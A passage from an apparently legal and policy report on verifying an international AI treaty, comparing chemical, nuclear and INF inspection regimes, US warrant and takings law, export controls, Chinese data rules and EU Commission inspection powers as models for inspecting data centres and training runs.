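Governments can also take the milder step of asking another state for an explanation, which it must supply within ten days, or of inviting the OPCW to examine an incident on their own territory. Ukraine invited the OPCW in 2024, and two laboratories found the riot control agent CS in the samples Ukraine provided.

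For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would remove the main political obstacle, but the trigger would be hard to set. In the earlier example, ordinary inefficiency could explain 17 million missing chip-hours. A trigger sensitive enough to catch a hidden run of that size would also send inspectors to many sites that were only inefficient. It would probably work better if it first led to a request for records, and to a visit only if the answers were poor.

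### How managed access protects secrets

*Managed access* means inspectors and the state agree on limits to what the inspectors see, so that the inspectors can answer their question without learning unrelated secrets. In a challenge inspection, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings to inspect instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it can let only one inspector into a particular area.

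If the state withholds access to something, such as a machine it has covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the item has nothing to do with the suspected breach. It could lift part of the cover, for example, or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The annex lets a state take account of constitutional limits on searches and protect its national security, but it can't use either to hide a breach. In the United States, officials would seek a criminal warrant if an owner refused a challenge inspection.

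Companies can use similar measures in routine inspections, but the UK government advises them to use these sparingly, because a site that covers everything looks suspicious and will get more questions. The same would be true of a developer that marked every server as confidential.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whoever owns it. Operators count and measure their material, the state reports the totals, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. (In the European Union, the Euratom treaty also gives the European Commission direct powers over operators.)

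Each facility's inventory lists the type, quantity, form and location of its material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that companies submit a confidential equivalent for data centres, covering chips, memory, storage and networking hardware. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no central body has the authority to demand it. A national regulator could collect the same lists under its country's law, and an inspectorate could take them over later.

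Under a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector. The agency proposes a name, and the state has 30 days to answer. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. On routine visits, inspectors have access only to records and to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. They give at least 24 hours' notice for plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice for others, but they can make some visits unannounced.

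These rules work for material that a state has declared. They did little to reveal the secret weapons programme that Iraq ran before 1991, and in 1997 the Board approved a model *Additional Protocol* that gives the IAEA wider access. About 140 states have brought such a protocol into force. It lets inspectors visit other buildings on a nuclear site and places such as uranium mines and research centres that hold no nuclear material. The IAEA must give the state at least 24 hours' written notice with the reasons for the visit. The minimum is two hours if inspectors are already at the site for another inspection, and it can be less in exceptional cases.

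Two hours' notice gives a building manager little time to empty a laboratory. A similar rule would help in data centres, where inspectors who had come to count chips could ask to see a second hall before anyone rearranged the cables. But it would help only with physical evidence, because staff could easily delete logs in two hours.

Sometimes a state can't provide access, for instance because its constitution protects a private owner. At some locations away from nuclear sites, the protocol then requires the state to make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the IAEA by other means. If inspectors want environmental samples from a place the state never declared, they may have to take them at a neighbouring site. Tiny uranium particles drift and cling to surfaces for years, so these samples can still provide evidence. A training run leaves no such trace nearby, so an AI treaty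 would have to specify other evidence, such as the provider's bills or the utility's meter readings.

The protocol also makes it easier to appoint inspectors, since a state accepts a proposed inspector unless it objects within three months. It allows managed access too, including to protect commercial secrets, as long as the IAEA can still establish that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the place inspected.

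If the IAEA decides that its information isn't adequate for its job, it can ask for a *special inspection*, which may go beyond the agreed strategic points. Unlike a challenge inspection, this doesn't require an accusation from another government. The IAEA must consult the state and get its agreement to the additional access. If the state refuses, the IAEA's Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it without delay. The IAEA has hardly ever used this procedure. Romania's new government invited a special inspection in 1992 to clear up what its predecessor had done, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

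Unlike special inspections, visits under the Additional Protocol have become ordinary. This is probably because a special inspection implies serious distrust, while the IAEA can present a protocol visit as a check that many countries receive. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore put as much access as possible into the routine rules and rely little on emergency powers.

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have accepted much less inspection than its other members. They choose which civilian facilities to open to the IAEA, and the United States' Additional Protocol lets it exclude activities with direct national security significance. This is an awkward precedent for AI, because a treaty that gave the leading states the same privilege would exempt the data centres that matter most.

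### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The United States once accepted permanent foreign inspectors at a private plant. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, it and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Soviet and later Russian inspectors checked the traffic leaving a plant in Magna, Utah, where the company Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. About thirty American inspectors did the same job for 13 years at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and lived beside it. That factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage, so satellite images alone could not show what was in a crate.

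The Soviet government owned Votkinsk and could instruct its managers, but Hercules was a private company with no obligations under the treaty. The US government appears to have relied on the company's agreement rather than a law compelling it. Hercules depended heavily on military work, so the government was also one of its main customers and could settle the practical terms with it. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the On-Site Inspection Agency, an American unit created in 1988, trained the US inspectors and escorted the Soviet ones.

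A government could use the same leverage over an AI developer that wants defence contracts. It would have less over a company that earns most of its money from the public, and none over one that already sees government work as a nuisance. The Utah arrangement also concerned a single plant, so individual negotiation was practical. With hundreds of data centres, any owner could hold out for better terms, so a general law would be more reliable.

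The two gates suggest a way to watch a data centre without entering the halls. Inspectors didn't need to follow every step of missile production, because a finished missile had to leave by road or rail in something big enough to hold it. A finished AI model can leave through a cable, where the network tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed would do roughly what the inspectors at Votkinsk did. But unlike a missile, a model can be useful to its developer even if it never leaves the building where it was trained.

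Wasil and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons allowed continuous monitoring at certain factories, but its successor, New START, did not. They think the expense of permanent inspectors and greater trust may explain the change. Russia stopped New START inspections in 2022, so the United States could no longer check Russia's declarations on site.

### Where a data centre differs

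In all three systems, inspectors deal with the owner through the government. Even the "facility agreement", which sets out how the OPCW will inspect a particular Schedule 2 plant, is a contract between the OPCW and the state, and the company that owns the plant doesn't sign it. This arrangement suits a chemical plant, which is in one country and usually has one operator who knows what happens there.

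A cloud data centre may serve thousands of customers, many of them abroad, and its owner may not know what they run. Inspectors examining one customer's training run may also see a bank's accounts or a hospital's patient records. Managed access could protect the other customers if the owner can separate their machines and files from those being inspected. A treaty could require large training runs to use chips that the owner can isolate in this way, and require customers to agree to inspection as a condition of renting those chips.

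The perimeter is also a poor guide to what inspectors need. The chemical annex draws it at least ten metres outside the buildings, but much of the evidence may be abroad, as in the earlier three-state example. An AI inspection mandate should name the run and the chips, and cover the records wherever the company keeps them. Under the chemical treaty, a state whose facility is in a country outside the convention must do everything necessary to get inspectors in and, if it fails, show that it tried. But that rule applies to places under the state's own jurisdiction or control, which would often exclude a private company's foreign data centre.

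A bigger problem is that evidence can disappear much faster. Dismantling a chemical production line takes days and tends to leave residues, but an engineer can delete logs in seconds, so the five days before a challenge inspection would be far too long. The exit watch wouldn't help much either, because it covers vehicles and not data sent over cables or carried in pockets. At two bytes per parameter, the declared model with 10¹² parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a bank card. An employee could carry the drive past inspectors, who have no right to search her.

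Shorter notice would help, but even during an unannounced visit, someone could delete evidence before the inspectors reach it. The evidence has to be safe before anyone suspects a breach. Data centres could routinely send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, so that inspectors could detect any later change or gap. The owner could still destroy the originals, but would then have to explain why records it had certified no longer existed.

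Trade secrets are harder to protect in AI inspections because the evidence inspectors need is often itself secret. At the thiodiglycol plant, inspectors can weigh the product and read the invoices without learning the details of the process. To confirm what a developer trained, an AI inspector may need the code, the data and the model itself. The usual measures of managed access, such as covering screens and logging off computers, would hide that evidence. The rule that limits a chemical test to whether a listed substance is present is a better precedent. The secure re-runs described earlier could likewise report only whether the training run matched its declaration.

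Companies may not trust such a test at first, and governments have sided with them before. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. Inspectors could also leak information. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service. If an AI inspectorate had the same pay and the same limit, inspectors would regularly leave knowing one developer's methods, and that developer's competitors would be the most eager to hire them. The inspectorate would need to pay much better and bar its inspectors from working for developers for some time after they leave.

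## Turning a treaty duty into lawful entry under national law

A government that wants to honour an AI treaty may still lack the legal power to get inspectors into a private building. The United States matters most because it has many developers and data centres, and because its Supreme Court has ruled on what happens when no national law implements an international duty.

The Texas authorities never told José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican on death row for murder, that he could ask his consulate for help, although a 1963 treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had breached this duty to him and 50 other Mexicans and owed them a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to give effect to the ruling, but a Texas court refused to reopen Medellín's case.

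In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Texas, which executed Medellín that August. The Court accepted that the United States had a duty under international law, but held that the duty was not domestic law. A treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to carry it out, or if the treaty is *self-executing*, meaning that the United States ratified it for courts to apply directly. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice, which the majority read as a promise of later political action. The Charter's only remedy for a breach is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. President Bush could not turn the promise into domestic law himself, because only Congress can do that.

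Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that the wording of a treaty among many countries proves little about its domestic effect. A treaty needs an act of Parliament to take effect in British law, for example, while Dutch courts can apply many treaties directly. The Harvard Law Review comment *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) describes a disagreement between two American scholars. Carlos Vázquez argued that courts should presume treaties to be self-executing, while John Yoo argued that the framers of the Constitution expected treaties to need legislation.

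After Medellín, the drafters of an AI treaty can't count on Vázquez's presumption that treaties are self-executing. If the treaty obliged the United States to "provide access", that duty alone would not give an inspector a legal right to enter a private data centre in Virginia. Declaring the treaty self-executing would help only a little, since American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot by itself create a crime, such as refusing entry to an inspector. The president could admit inspectors to the government's own laboratories, but Congress would have to pass a law requiring other laboratories to admit them.

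### How officials get into an American chemical plant

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998, and the Act's inspection rules are now in the U.S. Code title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. If the OPCW wants to make a routine visit to an American plant that produces thiodiglycol, the government sends the owner a notice with the inspectors' names and the basis for choosing the site, and asks for consent. The owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason".

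If the owner refuses, the Commerce Department, which handles most private plants, asks a federal judge for an *administrative warrant*. This is permission for a regulatory inspection, on a lower standard than a criminal search. The judge normally hears only from the government, so the owner can't delay matters by arguing first. The government has to submit a sworn statement that covers these points:

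- The convention is in force for the United States, and the plant has to report under it.
- The purpose of the visit is to check the plant's declarations.
- The inspectors want to see certain listed items, documents and areas, between stated dates.
- The plant has had no more than one routine inspection that year.
- The OPCW chose the plant by the convention's own method.

If the statement covers everything, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. She doesn't consider whether the owner has done anything wrong.

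A warrant for a challenge inspection is harder to get. If the site refuses entry, the government needs a criminal warrant and must show probable cause, meaning evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe that someone broke the law. It has to give the judge the accusing state's evidence. If that state held back its best material to protect a spy, the judge might find the rest too weak. The United States would then have to offer other proof that the site was not in violation.

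The act makes it an offence to wilfully refuse an inspection that it authorises. Since an owner is free to withhold consent, the offence presumably applies only once there is a warrant. The maximum fine was originally $25,000 a day, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999) now set it at $48,119. Under the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly refuses can also go to prison for up to a year, and a federal court can order the owner to open the site.

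The fines would be small for a large AI developer. A developer that kept inspectors out for the whole 69-day training run in the earlier example would owe at most $3.3 million, about 0.2% of the $1.5 billion that its 50,000 chips cost. An AI statute would need fines based on a company's revenue or the value of its chips. The court order could be more useful than the fines, because a judge can keep raising the penalty for defying it.

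The act also limits what inspectors can see once inside. They can examine records, processes and equipment, but not research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. Copying these exclusions into an AI statute could be a serious mistake, because a developer could call its training code, checkpoints and evaluation records research data. The treaty would have to name those items expressly.

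### Samples and the president's veto

The company may volunteer a chemical sample. If it doesn't, the government can require one, unless officials find, for instance, that taking it would be unsafe, would needlessly disrupt the plant or would threaten national security. The owner then chooses who takes the sample. No sample may leave the United States for analysis, so any analysis that can't be finished on site has to be done in an American laboratory. Other countries may find the results less convincing, especially if they suspect the American government itself.

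A similar rule for AI would do less damage, because inspectors could carry out their secure re-runs near the developer without taking the code or the model abroad. The rule might even make the treaty easier for Congress to accept.

The president's veto is a bigger problem. The 1998 act lets him deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention doesn't let a state refuse a challenge inspection for that reason, so he could break the treaty while acting lawfully at home. The act doesn't require him to convince a judge or offer the inspectors another way to settle their doubts. If an AI statute contained the same clause, a president could shield any developer whose work he considered strategically important. Congress would probably insist on some security exception, but it could limit the exception to identified machines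 and require the government to offer other evidence.

### A faster route for nuclear inspectors

In 2006 Congress passed a similar law for the IAEA's Additional Protocol. It forbids any visit under the protocol in the country without the US government's authorisation. Officials again ask for consent and go to a judge if the owner refuses. The law explicitly defines "person" to include corporations, so companies could not argue that the term excludes them, an argument that divided the Lebanon tribunal's judges.

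Under the U.S. Code, the government can justify its choice of site for a nuclear inspection in two ways. It can present specific evidence that a report is wrong or incomplete and that the site contains proof. Or it can show that it chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria, which requires no suspicion. Either way, an administrative warrant is enough, whereas a chemical challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant. The nuclear law is the better model for AI, where the first sign of a breach might be a few million missing chip-hours.

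For the protocol's visits at two hours' notice or less, officials can enter without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches allows. Congress therefore created a fast procedure without settling when it would be legal. Obstruction carries up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Code, compared with one year under the chemical law. If the government can't provide access to a place, it may ask a neighbour to let the inspectors in, according to the copy of the Commerce Department's rules on CustomsMobile.

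The U.S. Code bars inspection of any current or former defence or energy department site with direct national security significance. American officials accompany the inspectors at all times, and citizens of countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism can't take part.

Before inspectors can take environmental samples, the president has to tell Congress that the sampling is necessary to help the IAEA detect secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. Congress specified that "setting a good example" is not a sufficient reason. Yet in the same law's findings, Congress justified American participation partly as encouragement to others. Congress might be equally reluctant to open American data centres mainly so that China would open its own.

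Officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies can't join nuclear inspectors on a visit to a private site, presumably so that the owner doesn't risk unrelated fines. This restriction would be worth copying for AI inspections, because a developer might be more willing to admit inspectors if it knew they wouldn't bring copyright or tax investigators.

### Why the judge is there

The warrants in both laws reflect Supreme Court decisions about more ordinary inspections. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. The court held that the Fourth Amendment also protects business premises. But in a companion case, it made inspection warrants easier to get by letting officials justify a routine inspection with reasonable standards for choosing an area, without evidence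 against the particular building.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The court upheld his right to do so, five to three. It added that a warrant could rest on a general plan based on neutral criteria, an idea Congress later wrote into the nuclear law.

An AI inspection programme could probably meet this standard. The regulator might plan to visit every data centre with more than 50,000 advanced chips once a year and choose smaller ones at random. It could then get a warrant for any of these sites without suspecting the owner of wrongdoing. For an extra visit, it would need specific evidence, such as power readings that didn't match the company's declaration.

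Entry without a warrant would be riskier. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard because the business was closely regulated. Such a search is lawful if the government has a substantial interest in the regulation, needs surprise visits to enforce it, and follows rules that limit where, when and how officials search. An AI statute would fit these conditions quite well, since a company could delete its logs while officials applied for a warrant.

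AI development would be hard to classify as closely regulated. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The majority noted that the court had recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels, which it said posed no clear and significant risk to the public. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that lower courts had recognised many others, including barbershops and rabbit dealers.

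The government could argue that a model that could help someone build a weapon is much more dangerous than a hotel. But federal regulation of AI development is new and limited, so a judge might well reject the comparison with mining or firearms. Cautious legislators would provide for warrants from the start, with a judge on call at all hours, and allow warrantless entry only where evidence was about to disappear.

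The Patel ruling does offer a way to protect records. The hotels were entitled to have a neutral person review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. If the police suspected that someone would alter a register, they could guard it until the hearing. An AI statute could likewise let officials freeze a data centre's logs until the company's hearing, so that inspectors would know the files hadn't changed.

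### Paying for lost secrets

A company could also object that an inspection takes its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given a federal agency health and safety data on its pesticides. If the agency disclosed data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, that could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted knowing that the agency might disclose it, because it had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell its product.

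The U.S. chemical law lets a company sue the United States if an OPCW inspector takes or reveals its secrets. The company must give a year's notice, while the government seeks redress through diplomacy. Once the company has made a plausible initial case, the government has to disprove it. If a court holds the United States liable for what a foreign inspector did, the inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions. The United States can also refuse visas to inspectors who wilfully leak secrets, and to their spouses and young children.

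Applying these rules to AI would be expensive. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars, and the government would have trouble proving that the leak came from a hacker or a departing employee and not from an inspector. If it had the burden of proof, it could end up compensating developers for thefts that had nothing to do with the treaty. Secure re-runs that give inspectors only a yes or no answer would reduce the risk of a leak and the number of plausible claims.

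Monitoring equipment raises a separate property question because it stays in the building. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept permanent cable television equipment was a taking, however small the equipment. A judge might see a network tap the same way. But in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the court said that the government can generally require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a licence or permit. A licence to operate a very large cluster would therefore be a better basis for permanent devices than a series of warrants, which expire.

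The chemical law forbids the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right, for purposes related to the convention, in return for a contract or another benefit. The same clause in an AI statute would hinder the use of inspection conditions in licences, so Congress should leave it out or at least make clear that it doesn't prevent such conditions.

### Foreigners with public power

In 1988, when on-site verification was becoming a normal part of arms control, two American lawyers published long studies of whether the Constitution allowed it. David Koplow treated the Fourth Amendment as a serious constraint on inspections of private property. Edward Tanzman was more optimistic and argued that carefully limited inspections could be lawful without a warrant.

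Ten years later, Yoo made a different argument against the chemical weapons treaty. The US Constitution sets out how the country must appoint officials who exercise significant federal power, so that the public can hold someone responsible for them. The OPCW, an international organisation in The Hague, appoints its own inspectors. Yoo argued that if these inspectors could search American companies, they would be exercising federal power without a valid appointment.

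The 1998 act avoids much of this problem. American officials ask for the warrant, accompany the inspectors and decide whether the owner must provide a sample. The OPCW still chooses which companies to search, but the judge has to approve the basis for the choice. Yoo's argument would be stronger against an AI inspectorate that could order a company to stop a training run, or switch off its chips remotely. Those powers should go to an American regulator, which could act on the inspectorate's findings.

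Congress expected lawsuits over the chemical law. Anyone subject to a search under the law can challenge the law's constitutionality, and until the end of 2000 courts had to give such cases priority over almost all other civil cases. An AI statute would need a similar priority rule that lasted longer, because a training run could end before an ordinary case reached trial.

An AI inspection statute modeled on the chemical and nuclear laws would probably survive a court challenge. The compromises that helped it survive, especially the presidential veto and the research exemption, would be more likely than a court ruling to make it ineffective.

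### One signature in Britain

Britain gets inspectors into chemical plants without going to a judge first. Under its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a minister can sign an authorisation that names the inspectors and describes the area. The authorisation gives the foreign inspectors themselves the rights of entry and inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government's escorts can ask the police for help, and the police may use reasonable force. The occupier can ask to see the authorisation, but no court can consider whether it is valid until the inspection is over.

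This procedure would suit AI better than the American one, because a minister could sign within minutes and the company couldn't gain time to edit its logs by going to court. But it gives owners less protection, and a minister who didn't want the inspection could decline to sign. Some countries' constitutions would also require a judge's approval. Elsewhere, an AI statute could combine the speed of the British procedure with prompt review by a judge afterwards.

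### When the company's consent is not enough

International inspectors may need legal authority even when a company is willing to admit them, because a government can forbid the company to let foreigners use its own product. The US did this in June 2026 with an order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it applied even to Anthropic's own employees who weren't US citizens.

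The government relied on export controls and the rule on *deemed exports*. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a Finnish engineer in California can count as an export to Finland. A Finnish inspector invited into Anthropic's office during those 18 days would therefore have needed a Commerce Department licence to try the two models. Under a similar order, so would any foreign evaluators among the third parties that Amodei promised to admit in September.

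The order may have gone beyond what the law allowed. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that says the software never leaves the country when a foreigner queries a model on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on 23 June. A week later, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

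The doubt about the order would be less helpful to an inspector who wanted to read the code. Under the export rules, releasing controlled source code to a foreigner is a deemed export even if the code never leaves the room. An AI statute should therefore exempt inspectors from the licence requirement for anything within their mandate. The drafters could adapt the exception in the Commerce Department's export rules for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

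Chinese law can also prevent a company from cooperating. Under article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021, organisations in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the government's approval. In serious cases, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan and may lose its licence. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data. An international inspectorate may not count as a foreign law enforcement body, but few managers would want to risk these penalties by relying on that. Article 36 also requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests in accordance with the treaties China has joined, so an AI treaty could name the office that gives approval and set a deadline for its decision.

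A data centre's owner also can't waive its customers' rights. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that offer storage or computing to the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' files. An owner could let inspectors count the chips, but it would usually need the developer's permission or a legal order to give them the developer's checkpoints. Customer contracts often add further restrictions.

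### What the new AI laws add

Recent AI laws in the United States rely mainly on documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These summaries could interest an inspector because they can cover a model before its release. But the developer writes them, and the law gives neither state officials nor foreign inspectors a right to enter a data centre to check them. New York's RAISE Act also relies on documents, although it creates a supervisory office within the state's financial regulator.

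California came closer to outside inspection with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to give access to an independent auditor every year, but each developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor. A foreign inspectorate might have learned something from the published version of the audit, but it could not have taken the auditor's place.

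China gives its own officials more power. Under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI services must cooperate with government inspections, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and provide technical help. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call in general terms for stronger AI safety supervision. Chinese officials could use the 2023 rules to help an inspectorate, much as British officials help inspectors at chemical plants, but the rules give foreigners no access of their own. They also don't cover research on models a company hasn't offered to the public, which is the stage an AI treaty would most need to reach.

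An American state couldn't easily solve the problem by inviting foreign inspectors itself. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and courts can strike down state laws that interfere with the president's foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The court ruled five to four that the law interfered with the president's decision to negotiate with European governments and companies instead. A state that gave treaty inspectors the right to enter its data centres while the federal government opposed the treaty would probably lose for the same reason.

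## Orders sent directly to companies in Europe and across borders

The European Union has probably gone further than any other international body in giving orders to companies. Its executive, the European Commission, can require a company to open its offices, hand over records or give access to an AI model, without permission from the company's government. But the Commission has no police. Its experience shows how much an AI inspectorate could achieve by sending orders directly to companies, and when it would need a state's help.

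### How the Commission searches a company

The European Commission has inspected companies suspected of price-fixing and similar offences since the 1960s. Its current powers come from *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002). It can send inspectors with a simple written authorisation, in which case the company may turn them away, or it can adopt a formal decision that the company must obey. The decision states the inspection's subject, purpose and start date, and the penalties for refusing. The Commission must consult the national competition authority before adopting a decision, but it doesn't need consent from that authority or a judge.

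The inspectors usually arrive without warning. According to the European Commission's *Inspections*, they can enter the premises, examine and copy business records, seal rooms and files, and question staff about the subject of the inspection. National officials may join them and have the same powers, as the European Commission (2021) explains in a note for companies. The company can call a lawyer, but the inspectors don't have to wait for the lawyer.

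Under article 23, a company that refuses to submit to an inspection or produces incomplete records can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover. Article 24 adds a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, that means a fine of up to €200 million, plus up to €2.7 million a day. The American law on chemical inspections caps penalties at $48,119 a day.

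Commission inspectors can't force their way into a company's premises. If the company resists, article 20 obliges the member state to help them, with police if necessary. The company owes a duty directly to the Commission, and the host state has a separate duty to make the company comply.

### What a national judge may review

In January 1987, Commission officials came to the offices of Hoechst, a German chemicals company they suspected of fixing the prices of plastics. Hoechst refused to let them in without a court warrant. The German competition authority applied for one, but a Frankfurt court turned it down because it had seen no facts to support the suspicion. The Commission obtained a warrant at the end of March and got in two days later, more than ten weeks after its first attempt. That is slightly longer than the 69-day training run in the earlier example. Hoechst paid 1,000 ecus (the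 forerunner of the euro) a day for the delay, 55,000 in total.

Hoechst challenged the inspection, and in 1989 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the Commission. The judges accepted that the Commission had to follow national procedures when it wanted to use force. But a national court could check only that the Commission's decision was authentic and that the force would not be arbitrary or excessive. It could not decide for itself whether the inspection was necessary.

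This left national judges unsure how to tell whether force was excessive without knowing what the Commission suspected. A French court asked the Court of Justice about this in the case of Roquette Frères, a maker of food ingredients. In 2002 the Court ruled that the Commission must explain its suspicions in some detail, including what evidence it is looking for and how it thinks the company was involved. The national judge may ask for more explanation, and may refuse to authorise force if the suspected offence is too minor to justify it. But the judge can't demand the evidence in the Commission's file, and only the EU's own courts can annul the inspection decision.

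This would suit AI inspections better than the American rule on chemical challenge inspections, which requires the judge to see the accusing state's evidence. An inspectorate could tell a judge that a site's power readings don't match its declaration without naming the employee who pointed this out, though the judge would have to trust that the employee existed. That may be acceptable in the EU, where a higher court can later examine the Commission's reasons, but an AI treaty would need to create a court with the same role.

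The inspection also has to keep to its subject. In 2011 the Commission inspected Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, over its supply of electricity to trains. It had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate complaint against one of the company's subsidiaries. They found documents relating to that complaint, and the Commission ordered two further inspections. In 2015 the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission didn't need a judge's approval in advance, because the company could challenge an inspection afterwards. But it annulled the decisions ordering the two further inspections, because the inspectors should not have been told about the other complaint. AI inspectors who came to check one training run could face the same objection if they had been told about other suspicions.

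Private homes have more protection than offices. Under article 21, inspectors can search the home of a director or employee only if they reasonably suspect that it contains business records that could help prove a serious offence. A national judge must approve the search beforehand, even if national law wouldn't require this for an office. The inspectors may read and copy records there, but may not seal anything or question anyone. In Hoechst, the Court said that the right to respect for the home protects personal freedom and so doesn't cover company offices. The European Court of Human Rights has since extended some of this protection to offices. The rule would matter for AI because an engineer may keep a copy of a model on a drive at home.

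### A broken seal and deleted messages

In May 2006, inspectors at the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, an energy company, collected more documents than they could list in a day. They locked the documents in a room overnight and put a plastic seal across the door. In the morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels the seal off. E.ON suggested that a cleaner's chemicals, vibration or the seal's age might have made the word appear. The European Commission fined the company €38 million in 2008, and the EU courts upheld the fine in 2010 and 2012.

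The Commission only had to prove that someone had broken the seal, at least through negligence, while E.ON was responsible for it. It did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room or taken a document. This rule would be useful to AI inspectors, who often could not prove what had happened to data while they were away. A treaty could penalise a company for breaking a seal on a server rack or disconnecting a monitoring device, whatever reason the company gave.

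Later cases concerned data. In 2012 the Commission fined EPH, a Czech energy company, and a subsidiary €2.5 million after staff diverted incoming emails and unblocked an email account that inspectors had asked them to block. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. This was half what the Commission would otherwise have imposed, because the company cooperated once inspectors discovered the deletion. In both cases staff interfered with evidence while inspectors were in the building, and even a large fine doesn't always recover such evidence.

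### Nuclear inspectors with a court behind them

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 gives the Commission stronger powers over companies that handle nuclear material. Under article 77, the Commission must make sure they don't divert this material from its declared uses. Articles 78 and 79 require them to declare the basic technical features of their plants and to keep operating records, and article 80 lets the Commission make them deposit surplus material.

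Inspectors have a right of entry under article 81. The Commission must consult a country's government before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the inspector has access "at all times" to all relevant places and data, and to everyone whose work involves the material. The state can send an official along, provided this doesn't delay the inspector.

If a company refuses entry, the Commission asks the president of the Court of Justice, who has three days to decide, for an order to carry out the inspection by force. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and ask for the president's approval afterwards. In either case, the state's authorities must get the inspectors in. The emergency procedure combines quick entry with prompt review by a judge, as suggested earlier for AI inspections.

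Inspectors with a right to go everywhere may still be unable to see what they need. At Sellafield, a British nuclear site, high radiation and murky water in an old storage pond, B30, kept the Commission's inspectors from checking the material properly. In 2004 the Commission used its power under article 82 to direct a state to end a violation, and ordered the United Kingdom to produce a plan to fix the problem. The Commission also had direct powers over the operator, but it probably chose to order the government because cleaning up the pond would take years and a great deal of public money.

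Under Article 83, the Commission can sanction a company by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, placing the company under outside administration for up to four months, or taking away some or all of its nuclear material. The state must ensure that these sanctions are carried out, and it must agree on who will run a company under administration.

The Commission used this last power against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany. The company had sent enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it as the rules required. In August 1990 the Commission placed the company under administration for four months. The company challenged the decision, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 1993.

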